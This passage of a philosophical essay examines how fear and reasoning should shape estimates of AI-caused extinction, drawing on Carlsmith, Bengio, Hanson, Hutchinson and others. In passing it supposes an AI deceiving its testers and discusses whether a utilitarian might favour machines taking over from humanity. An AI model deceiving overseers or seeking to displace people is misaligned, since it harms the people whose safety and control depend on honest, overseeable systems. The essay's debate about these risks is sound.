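The other example is death. Everyone knows that they will die, but a patient who sees her scans and hears an estimate of months to live seems to learn it again. Carlsmith asks whether a gut feeling that we will live forever reflects any research on longevity. Gut feeling has a terrible record here, since most people spend most days without any sense that they will die, yet all of them do. If people can be this calm about something certain, their calm about extinction is poor evidence that it won't happen.

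The examples support Jonas's idea that people can use feeling to discover what they would lose, but they don't yet support using fear to revise the probability of losing it. The recruits hadn't grasped how bad it would be to see friends killed, but they may have known perfectly well how likely it was. Carlsmith writes that a journalist may have the accurate casualty count, but that he trusts the soldier to know what a casualty means. That seems right, but nobody would ask the soldier to forecast next month's casualties from what he had seen in one trench.

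### Surprise at what one had predicted

Carlsmith gives examples from his own reactions to AI in which his gut was wrong about what would happen. He had expected language models to improve quickly, and had no theory that predicted progress would stop. Yet when he tried the new models around the start of 2023, part of him was astonished. He had also failed to imagine that people would one day simply talk to advanced AI and be understood, although he had already spoken to Siri.

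In another case, a friend remarked that intelligent agents on Earth would soon be living in computer simulations, and Carlsmith agreed. Some months later, researchers put 25 artificial characters into a simulated town, where they organised a Valentine's Day party. Carlsmith looked at a picture of the town and felt more inclined to believe that he was living in a simulation. But a year earlier he would have said that such an experiment was very likely, so seeing it should hardly have changed his view.

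People interested in rationality often advise one another to notice when they are confused, because surprise suggests that they have misunderstood something. Carlsmith takes the phrase "noticing your non-confusion" from an acquaintance, Trevor Levin, to describe the opposite case, in which a person is shocked by an event and then realizes she would have predicted it if asked. She already had the information, but her gut feelings didn't reflect it.

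This suggests a test. Before the next AI model comes out, a person can write down what she expects it to do. If it does those things and she becomes alarmed, she has learned very little about the danger, so either she should have been alarmed already or she shouldn't be alarmed now.

A commenter on Carlsmith's essay describes having the same experience with COVID-19. When New York had only a handful of confirmed cases, the commenter had accepted that hundreds of thousands of people might die, and had emailed the university to suggest moving classes online. The commenter was still shocked when the university did so. This small example shows someone acting sensibly on a belief before feeling much about it, as the calm person says she can.

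### The arithmetic of a danger far away

In the essay, "doom" means an existential catastrophe caused by AI whose goals conflict with people's. This includes permanent disempowerment as well as extinction. Carlsmith wrote when GPT-4 was the newest of OpenAI's models, and asked readers to imagine GPT-6. Suppose someone thinks there is an 80% chance that it will be "scary smart", whatever she takes that to mean. If it is, she puts doom at 50%, and if it isn't, at 10%. Her overall credence should be

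0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 40% + 2% = 42%.

Most people don't calculate it this way. Someone asked about doom while GPT-6 is years away senses little danger and may just say 10%. Even if she considers the two cases separately, she may only reason in the abstract that a very capable GPT-6 would be somewhat worse news and put doom at 20% in that case. Her overall credence would then be 18%.

| How she judges a scary smart GPT-6 | Doom if it is scary smart (80% likely) | Doom if it isn't (20% likely) | Overall |
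|---|---|---|---|
| As she would if it were in front of her | 50% | 10% | 42% |
| From a distance | 20% | 10% | 18% |

The difference matters if she would in fact say 50% once she saw the machine. Carlsmith shows this with a bet on a ticket that pays $100 in the event of doom. He asks her to agree now to sell him the ticket for $30 if GPT-6 turns out to be scary smart. (He ignores the difficulty of collecting the money.) She expects to value the ticket at $20 then, so she agrees to what looks like a $10 profit. But when GPT-6 arrives, it horrifies her, and she now thinks the ticket is worth $50. She still has to sell it for $30, a loss of $20 by her own estimate.

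One reader commented that nobody has to accept suspicious bets. That is true, but people make decisions that work like bets whether they want to or not. A student who chooses a career or a legislator who votes down a safety law when they put the risk at 18% may not be able to reverse the choice if their estimate rises to 42%. The same reader objected that Carlsmith's future self can't send him any information, so any reasons for changing his estimate must be reasons he has today. That is also true, but imagining meeting the machine may lead someone to use reasons she already has and would otherwise neglect, which can improve her estimate.

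Carlsmith thinks he made this mistake himself. In a 2021 report he put the chance of doom by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that people would build sufficiently advanced AI by then at 65%. Dividing the first by the second gives about an 8% chance of doom if such AI were built. He then pictured himself facing machines that surpassed people at science, strategy and persuasion, and realised that he expected to be very scared, "more than 8% scared". He soon decided that 5% was too low.

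This step is weaker than the rest of the argument. An 8% chance that everyone dies is extremely frightening. A passenger who learned that her plane had an 8% chance of crashing would rightly be terrified. So Carlsmith would expect to be very scared whether the probability of doom was 8% or 50%. Volunteers waiting for an electric shock showed about the same fear whether the shock was likely or unlikely, which makes it even harder to infer a probability from a feeling. Carlsmith had a reason to revise his estimate if he expected his future self to *judge* doom more than 8% likely after looking at the evidence, but not if he expected only to be terrified.

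### How much more worried one can expect to become

Carlsmith explains that a rational person can sometimes predict which way her credence will move, although she should expect no change on average. Some people think she can never predict the direction, because she could simply move her credence now. Suppose someone is 99% sure that a candidate has won an election, and is about to open the newspaper. She should be 99% sure that her credence is about to rise. But it would rise by only one point, and there is a 1% chance that it will fall by 99 points, so the average change is zero.

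As a result, people who think doom unlikely should usually expect to become calmer, with their credence drifting towards zero as years pass without a disaster or as researchers learn to control AI. *My AI Vibes are Shifting* describes a fall from 5% to 1%, which is the direction someone at 5% should have thought more likely. A reader objected that the reasons given didn't justify a drop of that size. Carlsmith asks sceptics whether they really expect to feel safer as AI improves, or secretly expect to feel worse.

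There are exceptions, and he takes one from Grace. A woman in a boat on a river thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. She knows that if there isn't one, she will pass a sign after a mile saying so. If there is a waterfall, it has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill her, so she puts her chance of dying at 8%. There is an 80% chance that she will see no sign and raise her estimate to 10%, and a 20% chance that she will see the sign and lower it to zero. The average is still 8%, but she should expect to become more worried, even though she will probably survive.

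Many people's views about AI resemble this. Someone may think that AI will probably surpass human abilities in the coming decades but probably won't kill anyone when it does. As the first part comes true, her worry should grow for a while, but only a little. If the woman in the boat sees no sign and jumps to 50%, the missing sign doesn't justify so large a jump, because she had expected it to be missing.

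Carlsmith's general limit is that the chance of one's credence ever rising *x*-fold is at most 1/*x*, so the chance of a doubling is at most 50%, and of a tenfold rise at most 10%. Suppose someone's credence in doom is 2% and she thinks there is a 60% chance that it will one day reach 4%. Even if it fell to zero in every other case, the average would be 2.4%, above her current 2%. So she has to raise her credence now or accept that a doubling is less likely than she thought.

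The limit is very strict for people who give tiny probabilities. The philosopher David Thorstad once put the risk at one in five million. A person with that credence can allow at most a one in ten thousand chance that she will ever reach 0.2%, and one in fifty thousand that she will ever reach 1%. If she also thought it more likely than not that GPT-6 would be as impressive as it turned out to be, then learning that it is can't double her credence. If she tries it and comes to think doom is perhaps 1% likely, something was wrong with her original figure.

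Other sceptics say they will take the risk seriously once a leading scientific journal does. Carlsmith asks how likely that is. If they think there is a 10% chance that a journal will, and this would raise their credence to 1%, their credence should already be at least 0.1%. The same reasoning limits people who are nearly certain of doom. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) gives Yampolskiy's estimate as 99.99%. Someone with that estimate can expect at most a 1% chance that future evidence will lower it to 99%.

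### Numbers that nobody has thought through

Carlsmith admits that people can misuse this reasoning, and imagines someone demanding the probability that the next president will be a potato. The person asked says one in 10^50, is told that this is stupid, and changes it to one in 10^40. By the rule, she should have given an increase that large at most a one in ten billion chance. But she changed her answer because she hadn't thought about the question, not because she had received astonishing evidence, and neither number meant much. Thorstad might say something similar about his own figure, since he now calls it too generous and doubts that estimating the risk is methodologically sound.

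According to Axios, Hinton, who has recently put the probability at 10% to 20%, told CNN that people who give such numbers are "just giving you their gut feeling". If he is right, the calm person's 10% may come less from reasoning than she believes. She might have picked it up from the people around her without ever connecting it to what she expects to happen. Her calm and her number would then both be feelings of a sort, and she couldn't assume that she had considered the number more carefully.

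Carlsmith also reports that his worry fluctuates. On some days he can't see how things could go well, and on others he thinks the story sounds suspiciously specific. A person whose estimate of the risk keeps moving between 5% and 20% can't be following the evidence for long. If she is following the evidence, her chance of going from 5% to 20% is at most a quarter. Her chance of then returning to 5% is at most 84%, because her confidence in survival has to rise from 80% to 95%. One round trip therefore has a chance of at most 21%, and three in a row have a chance of less than 1%. If she expects to make the trip every week, her estimate partly reflects her mood. Grace suggests that people can keep only some of the considerations in mind at once, and that different ones stand out on different days. On that view, a person would do better to act on something like the average of her estimates over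 many days than on her estimate that day.

### When to trust a future fear

Someone who expects to be frightened later can still decide that the fear will be mistaken. Carlsmith gives the example of someone with a flying phobia who knows that once she is on board, she will think a crash much more likely. She shouldn't raise her estimate in advance, because nothing she will see from her seat bears on the airline's safety record, which she can look up at home.

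Carlsmith trusts his future self about AI because that self will have seen more, and because some matters require what he calls realisation, which a person may lack even when she has the right belief. In fairness, he adds, if he would listen to a future self who was more afraid, he must also listen to one who looked at an advanced AI and found it less alarming than expected. He knows that some people who once thought a machine that could plan or hold a conversation would be terrifying now use one while the rest of their lives feels unchanged, and conclude that it can't be what they were afraid of. He suspects that their earlier selves had imagined a less ordinary world, and that people get used to things quickly. He also cautions that picturing doom vividly can be bad for a person, whether or not it improves her estimate of the risk.

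The flying case shows that the two reasons leave out two conditions. The new information a person has when she is afraid must cause the fear, and it must bear on the danger. A researcher's fear meets both conditions if she becomes frightened because an AI deceived its testers in a way she had thought impossible, but neither if she becomes frightened because its voice was eerily human.

Robin Hanson, an economist who worked as an AI researcher from 1984 to 1993, thinks most fear of AI is of the second kind. In *Defy Your Neck-Hairs* he argues that people are instinctively wary of unfamiliar things, and that strange, powerful creatures make their neck hairs stand up. The instinct is often useful, because unfamiliar things are hard to predict. But he regards future AIs as humanity's descendants, which will inherit its humour, stories and laws. Natural selection favours creatures that help their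 descendants, however odd those descendants are. Our ancestors, though, could rarely affect anyone beyond their great-grandchildren, so people never evolved a fondness for distant descendants strong enough to outweigh the fear. Hanson says that once people are frightened enough, they care little how unlikely the harm is.

In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023), Hanson guesses that recent advances set off this old fear of outsiders by making human-level AI seem more real. Carlsmith also says the advances made AI seem more real, but the two disagree about the value of that change. Carlsmith thinks his gut was catching up with what he already knew. In Hanson's account, people were like nervous flyers.

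Hanson's explanation doesn't fit Carlsmith's history very well. A fear of outsiders can't have produced Carlsmith's belief in the danger, since he held the belief for years without the fear. The fear might explain why his estimate went up later. Hanson's explanation better fits people who became afraid first and then found reasons.

Even where this explanation of the fear fits, it doesn't show whether AI is dangerous. A commenter on *Defy Your Neck-Hairs* points out that people also evolved a fear of predators, parasites and hostile tribes, and would be right to fear AIs that behaved like these. Calling AIs our descendants isn't much reassurance either. A mother who learns that her son plans to kill her has good reason to fear him, even if she doesn't mind how he differs from her. Hanson argues in *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future* that our biological descendants will also have very different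 values and may come into conflict with us. But someone who mainly fears being killed can fairly reply that she expects to die long before those descendants exist.

In the Quillette article, Hanson also argues about the danger itself. He says that innovation mostly comes in small steps, that people test and monitor AI systems closely, and that AI is still at least decades from replacing workers in most jobs. If these arguments are good, they are reason enough to be less afraid, without a theory of where the fear comes from. If they fail, the fear may be fitting even if it began as a prejudice.

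### Changes of mind since 2023

OpenAI has since released a GPT-6, so anyone who answered Carlsmith's questions in 2023 can check her answers. A reader whose figures led to 42%, and who now finds GPT-6 scary smart, as she had thought most likely, should now put the risk at 50% if nothing else has changed. A reader who said 20% for that case and now says 50% has to find something else that surprised her, or admit that she underestimated the danger when it was further off.

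Carlsmith wrote in 2023 that he had more than doubled his 5% estimate. By his own rule, he should have thought beforehand that such a rise was less than 50% likely. Some of the rise was foreseeable. Becoming certain that advanced AI would arrive by 2070, without learning anything else, would have raised his estimate from 5% to about 8%, as with the woman in the boat. Any further rise means he had also become more pessimistic about what happens once such AI exists. He considered whether he had received enough worrying evidence to justify this, and concluded that he may just have been wrong. He said he would rather say "oops" than keep a bad estimate for the sake of consistency.

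In *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic*, published in November 2025, Carlsmith gives a "double-digit" probability that the technology AI companies are building will destroy humanity's whole future. He was already above 10% in 2023, so this may not be an increase. But he says he became more pessimistic by working out in detail the best plan he knows for making superintelligent AI safe. The plan is to get lucky, or else to have less capable AIs solve the problem. His rule applies little to this kind of change, because it describes an ideal reasoner who has already thought everything through and only ever learns new facts, while real people also learn by thinking about facts they already had.

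Liam Robins, who writes a newsletter, has published his working. In *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* (2026), he says his estimate was 3.38% a year earlier. That is a fivefold rise, which he should have given at most a 19% chance. He had originally gone through a list of arguments and reached 37.5%. This "seemed far too high", so he cut it by more than a factor of ten, on the grounds that past predictions of doom had failed, that skilled forecasters were unworried, and that AI developers and officials presumably knew what they were doing. In 2026 the arguments gave him 42.22%. This time he kept only the forecasters, whose median for a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity by 2050 was 0.88%, and gave their view 60% of the weight:

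0.6 × 0.88% + 0.4 × 42.22% = 17.42%.

If Robins had used the new method on the old 37.5%, he would have got about 15.5%, so nearly all of the rise came from changing the method, as he says. His objection to the failed prophecies is that few of them came from leading experts warning about their own field. That was just as true a year earlier, so he could have made most of the change then. This looks very much like Carlsmith's mistake of working out a number, finding it unbelievable, and looking for reasons to reduce it.

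That doesn't make the new number right. He gave the forecasters 60% of the weight, a choice he admits is largely arbitrary. If he had given them 80%, as he did before, the answer would have been about 9%. A sense that 37.5% was too high may have been a sound reaction to a bad list of arguments. He trusts the forecasters less partly because AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, and they had given only a 2.3% chance of that happening by then. Their estimates of the chance of catastrophe have also risen since earlier surveys. Forecasters rely on reasoning rather than emotion more than most people do, and they too seem to have underestimated how fast AI would progress.

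### Bengio's long calm

Yoshua Bengio, a professor at the University of Montreal, shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, for work that underlies today's AI. In May 2023 the BBC reported in a headline that he felt "lost" over his life's work. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio denies saying this and explains what he meant.

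Bengio had read a draft of *Human Compatible* (2019), in which the computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that people could lose control of AI systems more capable than humans if the systems' goals don't match what people intend. Bengio understood the argument but "had not fully digested what it meant emotionally" for himself and his career. He still believed that AI research was good for science and society, and he ignored the possibility of catastrophe.

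He had reasons for his calm, however. He thought human-level AI was decades or centuries away, and the systems in his laboratory were so incompetent that he found it hard to feel threatened by them. He expected society to benefit greatly from AI long before any danger arose. He also thought nobody could design safety measures for machines that would probably work quite differently from existing ones. Someone who believes this can accept Russell's argument and still have little to fear in their own lifetime. So his belief came only partly before his fear, because he didn't yet believe that the danger was close.

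When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, he first looked for its failures and found some. Within a month or two, he was more impressed than dismissive. GPT-4 reasoned even better, although as far as he could tell, its makers had changed little except the amount of computing power and training. He revised his estimate for human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence. TIME reports that his reaction to ChatGPT was "visceral", and that he needed all winter and much of the spring to adjust to it intellectually and emotionally.

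Bengio and Carlsmith were reacting to much the same systems, but Bengio had better grounds for changing his mind. He says the machines' mastery of language was completely unexpected. Carlsmith had expected it, which is why he was suspicious of his own alarm. A person who is surprised in her head as well as her gut has learned something about the world, and a sudden increase in worry may be exactly what the evidence calls for. Anyone who wants to know whether a frightened expert's conversion is worth following should therefore ask what the expert had predicted beforehand. (Bengio had been working for two years on a way to improve machine reasoning, so he perhaps had less excuse for surprise than most people.)

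Bengio also explains his earlier calm by saying that researchers want to see themselves as good people doing useful work, and that it is painful to think the work might be hugely destructive. He says human nature leads people to brush such thoughts aside or to find comfort in reassuring arguments. He told TIME it was like believing you had acted well all your life and then hearing that you had been building a bomb that would kill everyone. He also mentions his love for his young grandchild, and says that on some days he wishes he could push the thoughts away again.

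### What a motive for calm proves

People can have a motive for believing something true. A surgeon wants to think that her operations help people, and usually they do. So researchers who are still calm aren't necessarily fooling themselves. Even if Bengio's former colleagues would be hurt to discover that AI is dangerous, we can't infer from that whether it is.

If researchers have a motive to stay calm, their calm is weaker evidence that AI is safe. Suppose 95% of researchers would be calm if AI were safe, and 80% would be calm even if it were dangerous, because believing in the danger is so painful. If someone who puts the chance of danger at 10% meets one calm researcher, her estimate should fall only to about 8.5%. If she meets an alarmed one instead, it should rise to about 31%, because alarm is four times as common if the danger is real (20% against 5%). These figures are invented,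 but similar reasoning applies in court, where a witness who testifies against her own interest is usually more credible than one who testifies in favor of it.

This makes Bengio's testimony stronger evidence than that of an equally distinguished researcher who had nothing to lose by becoming alarmed. But it should not be worth 31% to someone who reads about him in a newspaper. Journalists look for famous scientists who have changed their minds. In a field with hundreds of prominent researchers, they would find several even if only 5% were alarmed, so the reader isn't hearing from a researcher chosen at random. Hinton's alarm adds some evidence, but less than a second independent judgment would. Bengio says the two reached similar conclusions without talking to each other, but they had read much of the same research and tried the same chatbots.

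Alarmed people have motives too. They may enjoy having seen what others missed, or have friends who would be disappointed if they changed their minds. Some people also suspect that AI companies talk about extinction because it makes their products sound powerful. A researcher who has publicly said he was wrong to be calm would be embarrassed to say he was wrong to be alarmed, so his later testimony is weaker evidence. Carlsmith suspects that if the danger turns out to be a fantasy, it will be connected with the flaws of those who believed in it, including his own.

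The public mood is no better a guide. Amodei complains in *The Adolescence of Technology* that some of the least sensible voices became prominent when worry about AI peaked in 2023 and 2024, often through sensational social media accounts. By 2025 and 2026, he says, politicians were thinking mostly about AI's opportunities. The technology had not become safer just because people had tired of the subject. Amodei runs Anthropic and so has his own motives, but the observation doesn't depend on trusting him.

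Carlsmith himself now has a strong motive to be calm. He joined Anthropic in late 2025 to help write the principles its AI model Claude is meant to follow, and he has decided for now to accept shares in the company. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic* he says that the conflict of interest is real, and that he wants the money partly to give away and partly for his own freedom and family. An Anthropic employee commented that, as far as he could tell, his own shares had almost no effect on his decisions. Another reader replied that people aren't aware of everything that influences them, which is surely right. A third thought that friends and colleagues who all believe the same thing might distort a person's judgement more than shares do, and that this applies to pessimists too.

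So neither a calm researcher nor a frightened one can rule out bias by looking inward and finding no motive. Each could ask how her argument would look if someone with the opposite interest had made it. Bengio similarly asks both sides, including himself, to explore the emotions behind their certainty. He thinks announcing certain doom is as closed-minded as dismissing the danger as science fiction.

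Bengio doesn't think that people must settle the argument before they act. According to the physicist Leo Szilard, he and Enrico Fermi disagreed in 1939 about a nuclear chain reaction, to which Fermi gave a 10% chance. Fermi thought being conservative meant playing down the possibility, while Szilard thought it meant preparing as though the reaction would work. Bengio uses the story to show that being cautious about what to claim is different from being cautious about what to do. A person can do both. Szilard's precautions were reasonable at 10% whether or not he was frightened, and they would have been reasonable even if the chain reaction had turned out to be impossible.

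## A mother's fear for her son and her judgement about humanity

Szilard could plan for a chain reaction without fearing it, but a parent who believes that AI may kill everyone can find it harder to set fear aside. Michelle Hutchinson (2026) describes her own case in *Feelings about the end of the world*. She belongs to the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good, and she was writing for other members who think humanity may not survive the next decade or two. When she reasons about AI, she thinks the risk is bad because it could destroy or permanently reduce "value across the universe for trillions of years". But her feelings are very often about her son, who might not reach adulthood.

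Carlsmith's gut and head disagreed about what would happen. Hutchinson's agree that the danger is real, but they respond to different losses. She also describes how her friends feel. One compares his life to crossing a very high glass bridge. He mostly looks ahead and everything seems normal, but sometimes he looks down and the vertigo overwhelms him. Another felt that the danger was real only after talking to someone in a similar family situation who had reacted strongly to it. These anecdotes don't show how common such feelings are.

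### A fear that stops at one child

Hutchinson's fear for her son isn't too strong, even though she judges that one boy's death would be a tiny part of what extinction would destroy. If a man hears that the national library has burned down and grieves mainly for the umbrella he left there, his feelings don't match his beliefs about the fire. Her case is different because a son deserves far more grief than an umbrella. If anything is missing from her feelings, it is a much greater distress about everyone else, which nobody could feel in proportion to the loss.

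Her fear could still lead her to choose badly. Suppose extinction is otherwise certain within ten years, and she can pay for one of two projects. One is sure to postpone extinction by a century. The other has a 1% chance of preventing it, in which case humanity will last a trillion years. The first project saves her son. The second adds ten billion years to humanity's expected future, 100 million times as much as the first, and will probably let him die. A mother who followed her fear would choose the first, and one who followed the judgement about trillions of years would choose the second. (Many people will suspect that the judgement, not the fear, has gone wrong here.)

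Real choices are rarely like this. An AI that killed everyone would kill her son and end humanity's future in the same event, so nearly any precaution against one is a precaution against the other. It therefore seems reasonable for her to let her love for him move her to act and to use her reasoning to keep track of how much is at stake.

The British philosopher Bernard Williams gave a reason to leave such feelings as they are. In *Persons, Character and Morality* (1976), he discusses a man who can save only one of two people in danger, one of whom is his wife. If the man thinks both that she is his wife and that it is permissible to save one's wife in such situations, Williams says he has "one thought too many", and that his wife might have hoped the first thought would be enough.

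In the same way, a mother would have one thought too many if she feared for her son because his death would reduce the value in the universe. Her fear doesn't need to come from a theory about humanity, and it isn't a poor substitute for one.

Defenders of impartial morality have a good answer to Williams. Peter Railton, for example, argued that a person can love his wife without calculating anything, as long as he would change how he lived if his way of loving her did too much harm to others. That seems to describe Hutchinson's position quite well. But Williams also thought that people without deep attachments would have too little reason to go on living, and so too little reason to care about impartial morality or anything else.

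Williams may be right about the man in his example, but that man is only choosing whom to rescue, not putting strangers in danger. Suppose the head of an AI company releases a system because it might cure her daughter, even though it might also kill everyone. Nobody would blame her for wanting her daughter cured, but she can't justify the release to other parents by saying "she's my daughter".

Bengio seems to feel both kinds of concern. Writing about his grandchild, who was then 20 months old, he describes his deep empathy for the boy and for "the multitudes" whose lives AI may destroy. It is hard to tell by introspection whether you feel for multitudes, or feel for one child and believe that the others matter as much. But even if a grandfather feels only for the child, his concern can extend much further. A boy of that age in 2023 could expect to live until about 2100, so a man who cared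 only about him would have reason to worry about the whole century. The man would also want the boy to have other people around him, and on Scheffler's view the boy's projects will depend on people who come later still.

### Extinction as an ordinary risk of dying

When a friend's spouse was diagnosed with a condition that had a 1% chance of being fatal, Hutchinson was very upset and couldn't imagine what the family was going through. Yet she isn't confident that humanity has even a 99% chance of surviving advanced AI, so she thinks everyone she knows, including her son, may be in at least as much danger as the patient. Her experience makes it hard to accept the excuse some people give for their calm, that extinction is too impersonal to fear.

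Converting a chance of extinction into a yearly risk makes it easier to compare with other ways of dying. If *r* is the chance of extinction in any one year, and it is the same every year, the chance of surviving ten years is (1 − *r*)^10. For someone who puts extinction within ten years at 10%, this must equal 0.9, so

*r* = 1 − 0.9^(1/10) ≈ 1.05%.

The danger probably isn't spread evenly, since more capable AI systems may be more dangerous, but the average is enough for comparison. In the Office for National Statistics' *National Life Tables, United Kingdom* for 2021 to 2023, the chance of dying within a year is roughly 0.1% at age 35, somewhat higher for men and lower for women. For a two-year-old boy it is 0.0165%, or about one in 6,000.

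| Chance of extinction within ten years | Average chance per year | Compared with all ordinary risks at age 35 | Compared with all ordinary risks for a boy of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.05% | about 10 times as high | about 64 times as high |
| 0.1% | 0.01% | about a tenth | about three-fifths |
| 1 in 5 million | 1 in 50 million | about 1/50,000 | about 1/8,000 |

A 10% chance of extinction within the decade, spread evenly, is about 1.05% a year. A 35-year-old who accepts that estimate believes AI is about ten times as likely to kill her this year as everything else combined. People in Britain don't ordinarily face a 1% chance of dying within a year until their sixties. The comparison is even more striking for children, because so little else threatens them. A British boy has a 0.45% chance of dying in his first year, which parents and hospitals work hard to reduce, and by her estimate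 the risk from AI is more than twice that.

Official mortality figures come from counting deaths, while the 10% is somebody's judgement, so comparing them can make a guess look like a measurement. If the true chance of extinction were ten times lower, it would only match the ordinary risk of dying at 35. There is good reason to doubt the estimate, but a person who sincerely holds it can't also say that the danger has nothing to do with her or her family. Someone who puts the chance at one in five million can say so much more reasonably, since she runs a greater risk whenever she goes shopping.

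The calculation shows that extinction is a personal danger, but not that everyone who believes in it should be terrified. Plenty of people of 62 have a 1% chance of dying within the year and sleep well. Still, a person who gives extinction a 10% chance is in a worse position than Hutchinson's friend. The condition carried a 1% chance in total, for one patient. A 10% chance of extinction is like hearing similar news about the whole family every year for ten years.

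Hutchinson notices that her fear for her husband differs from her fear for her son. Her husband's death has been her biggest fear for most of her adult life, but imagining that she would die too makes it slightly less sad. The same thought doesn't comfort her at all about her son. Part of what she fears in her husband's death may be having to live without him, and extinction would spare her that. When she thinks of her son, she minds that he would never grow up. A British boy of two can expect to live another 77 years, so a 10% chance of dying now would reduce his life expectancy by nearly eight years.

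A friend pointed out to her that AI can be expected to lengthen her son's life on average, because it could add many years if things go well. She finds this surprisingly reassuring. The arithmetic may be right, since a 10% chance that he dies very young would be offset by a gain of about nine years in the other 90% of cases. But he will actually have only one of these outcomes, either dying very young or living longer than he otherwise would have. It makes sense for her to fear the first and hope for the second, though hoping doesn't make the danger any less likely.

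### If the machines that replace people live well

If AI systems kill everyone, those systems might be conscious, enjoy their lives and spread through the galaxy. A utilitarian who counts everyone's welfare equally has to count theirs. If they are as numerous and as happy as future people would have been, the only welfare lost is that of the people now alive. On Greaves's figure of 10 quadrillion future people, that is less than a millionth of what would be lost if an asteroid killed everyone and left no intelligent life behind.

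This is awkward for anyone who wants to prevent extinction from AI mainly for the sake of the long-term future, because they have to argue either that the machines' lives would be worth less than human lives or that it matters whether the future belongs to human beings. Hutchinson can fear for her son without making either argument, because he would be dead however happy the machines were.

A utilitarian can reply that nobody knows whether these systems would be conscious or would want anything worth having. If there is a 50% chance that they would live as well as people, and otherwise their lives would be worth nothing, human extinction would still lose half of the future's expected value. That loss is equivalent to five quadrillion human lives, so she still has an overwhelming reason to prevent extinction. She could be nearly indifferent to it only if she were almost certain that the successors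 would live well.

But the uncertainty can also favor replacing people. If the machines had a 50% chance of living well, and living well meant living *three* times as well as people, the expected value of their future would be one and a half times that of the human future. A strict utilitarian would then have a reason to let the machines take over, though many people would reject utilitarianism before accepting that conclusion.

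In *The Human Prejudice*, Williams argues that human beings have no importance to the universe, high or low, because the universe has no point of view. People who feel insignificant when they think about the size of the cosmos are imagining that it might be judging them. Human beings are important to *us*, he says, and this is enough to explain much of how we treat one another. When we hear that people are trapped in a burning building, we send help because they are people, without asking how intelligent or self-aware they are. Someone who accepts this can object to human extinction without first showing that machines would enjoy the galaxy less than we would.

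The philosopher Peter Singer thinks that preferring humans in this way is a prejudice like racism. Williams answers that racists who have to defend themselves usually invent further claims, for instance about intelligence, that turn out to be false. People who help someone because she is human don't rely on such claims. A critic could say that this makes the preference even less reasonable, since nothing supports it. In *A Sensible Speciesism?*, Grau defends Williams against Julian Savulescu, who says that Williams underestimates the similarity to racism and ignores how arbitrary species membership is.

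AI makes Williams's position harder to defend in one respect. He points out that other animals can't ask people to justify themselves, so the only moral question about them is how we should treat them. An AI system could ask, and it might argue very well. Williams considers a similar case at the end of the essay, where he imagines benevolent and fair-minded aliens who conclude that the world would be better without us. He thinks the question for a human being would then be "Which side are you on?" People may reasonably refuse to help with their own replacement. But people have asked the same question in many unjust wars, so loyalty to one's own side can't justify everything one might do to the other.

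Hutchinson can object to her son's death without favouring humans over machines. If a burglar kills a man, moves into his house and enjoys it just as much, total welfare may be no lower, but the burglar has still done something terrible to him. The same would be true of machines that killed eight billion people and then flourished. This argument wouldn't apply if people gradually stopped having children and left the world to the machines, though someone who loved humanity would still be sorry that it ended.

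One weakness of personal concern is that it can give people in different situations opposite reasons. Hutchinson says that if a parent's child has cancer, the hope of an early medical breakthrough could easily eclipse other emotions. Suppose a ten-year pause in AI development would cut the chance of extinction from 10% to 5%. The pause would lower a healthy two-year-old boy's risk of death by five points, and he is unlikely to need a new medicine in the meantime. Suppose also that a girl has a 50% chance of dying of cancer, and that without the pause there is a 20% chance of finding a cure in time. Skipping the pause would lower her risk from cancer by ten points and raise her risk from extinction by five. The two mothers could agree on every probability and love their children equally, yet one would want the pause and the other would oppose it.

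Neither mother is being unreasonable, but a government has to choose one policy for both families. It has to compare how many people would die with and without the pause, and decide whether to count future generations, rather than ask which mother loves her child more.

### Improving the world without feeling its sadness

Hutchinson sometimes thinks she should face the future more squarely, "feelings and all". She believes this could help her come to terms with many things, but she fears her son's death isn't one of them. Her considered view is that people have a duty to help improve the world, not to feel its sadness. She says that someone who would go blind from staring at the sun should measure its brightness with instruments.

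Like Fritz, she thinks that a person can be better off feeling less distress than a danger deserves. She disagrees with Anders, who thought people had a duty to try to be afraid. Her view that there is no such duty is plausible. If a firefighter calmly carries a family out of a burning house, the family can't complain that she wasn't upset enough. There is some evidence on the separate question of whether people do more good when they feel less.

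Spencer Greenberg, who runs the self-improvement website Clearer Thinking, surveyed people who work on existential risk, animal welfare and similar causes. *Spencer Greenberg on staying sane while trying to save the world* (Rodriguez, 2026) summarises the results and Rodriguez's interview with him for the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours. Between 60 and 110 people answered each question, most of them aged 25 to 45. Few seemed to have an anxiety disorder or clinical depression, but 52% said psychological difficulties at least moderately reduced their effectiveness, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving.

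The most common difficulty was switching off from work, which 68% reported. Burnout affected 59%, guilt 56% and anxiety or worry 54%. Fewer reported hopelessness or depression (29%) or fear of death (22%), which could mean their own death or anyone else's.

These figures suggest the work is hard on people, but they are weak evidence about fear of extinction. Junior doctors and people who start companies also struggle to switch off, and Greenberg and Rodriguez describe no comparison group of such people. Some of the respondents work on factory farming and may not expect extinction. The figures could be too low if the people who suffered most had already left the field, or too high if those people were especially keen to answer. With just 80 respondents, even a random sample would show only that the true share who fear death is probably between 13% and 31%.

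Rodriguez is still drawn to the idea that constant fear is the correct response because it is "proportionate to the truth". Greenberg answers with a thought experiment from the therapist David Burns, in which Rodriguez can set her fear to any level with a dial. She says at once that she would turn it down a long way, though not to zero. Her two reactions are compatible, because fear can be proportionate to a danger and still be stronger than is prudent.

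Greenberg thinks that alarm prepares people for drastic action over a short period but harms their health and work if it goes on for years. He compares people who never rest with an athlete who trains at full intensity every day and gets injured. A friend of his who is afraid of flying flies only after checking that the weather is perfect. After each safe flight, the friend concludes that checking kept him safe, so his fear never fades. Greenberg thinks that people who read every alarming story about AI are often doing something similar, and he guesses that at least 97% of the time they learn of no new danger. These are a well-read practitioner's opinions about anxiety in general, and the survey didn't test them.

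One of Hutchinson's friends had a couple of months of low mood when AI advanced faster than expected. Another person finds it hard to make normal decisions because they can no longer picture the stages of a child's life. Hutchinson is cautious about exploring her own feelings for long in case it permanently damages her ability to enjoy things and be productive, but she says she doesn't know whether this worry is realistic.

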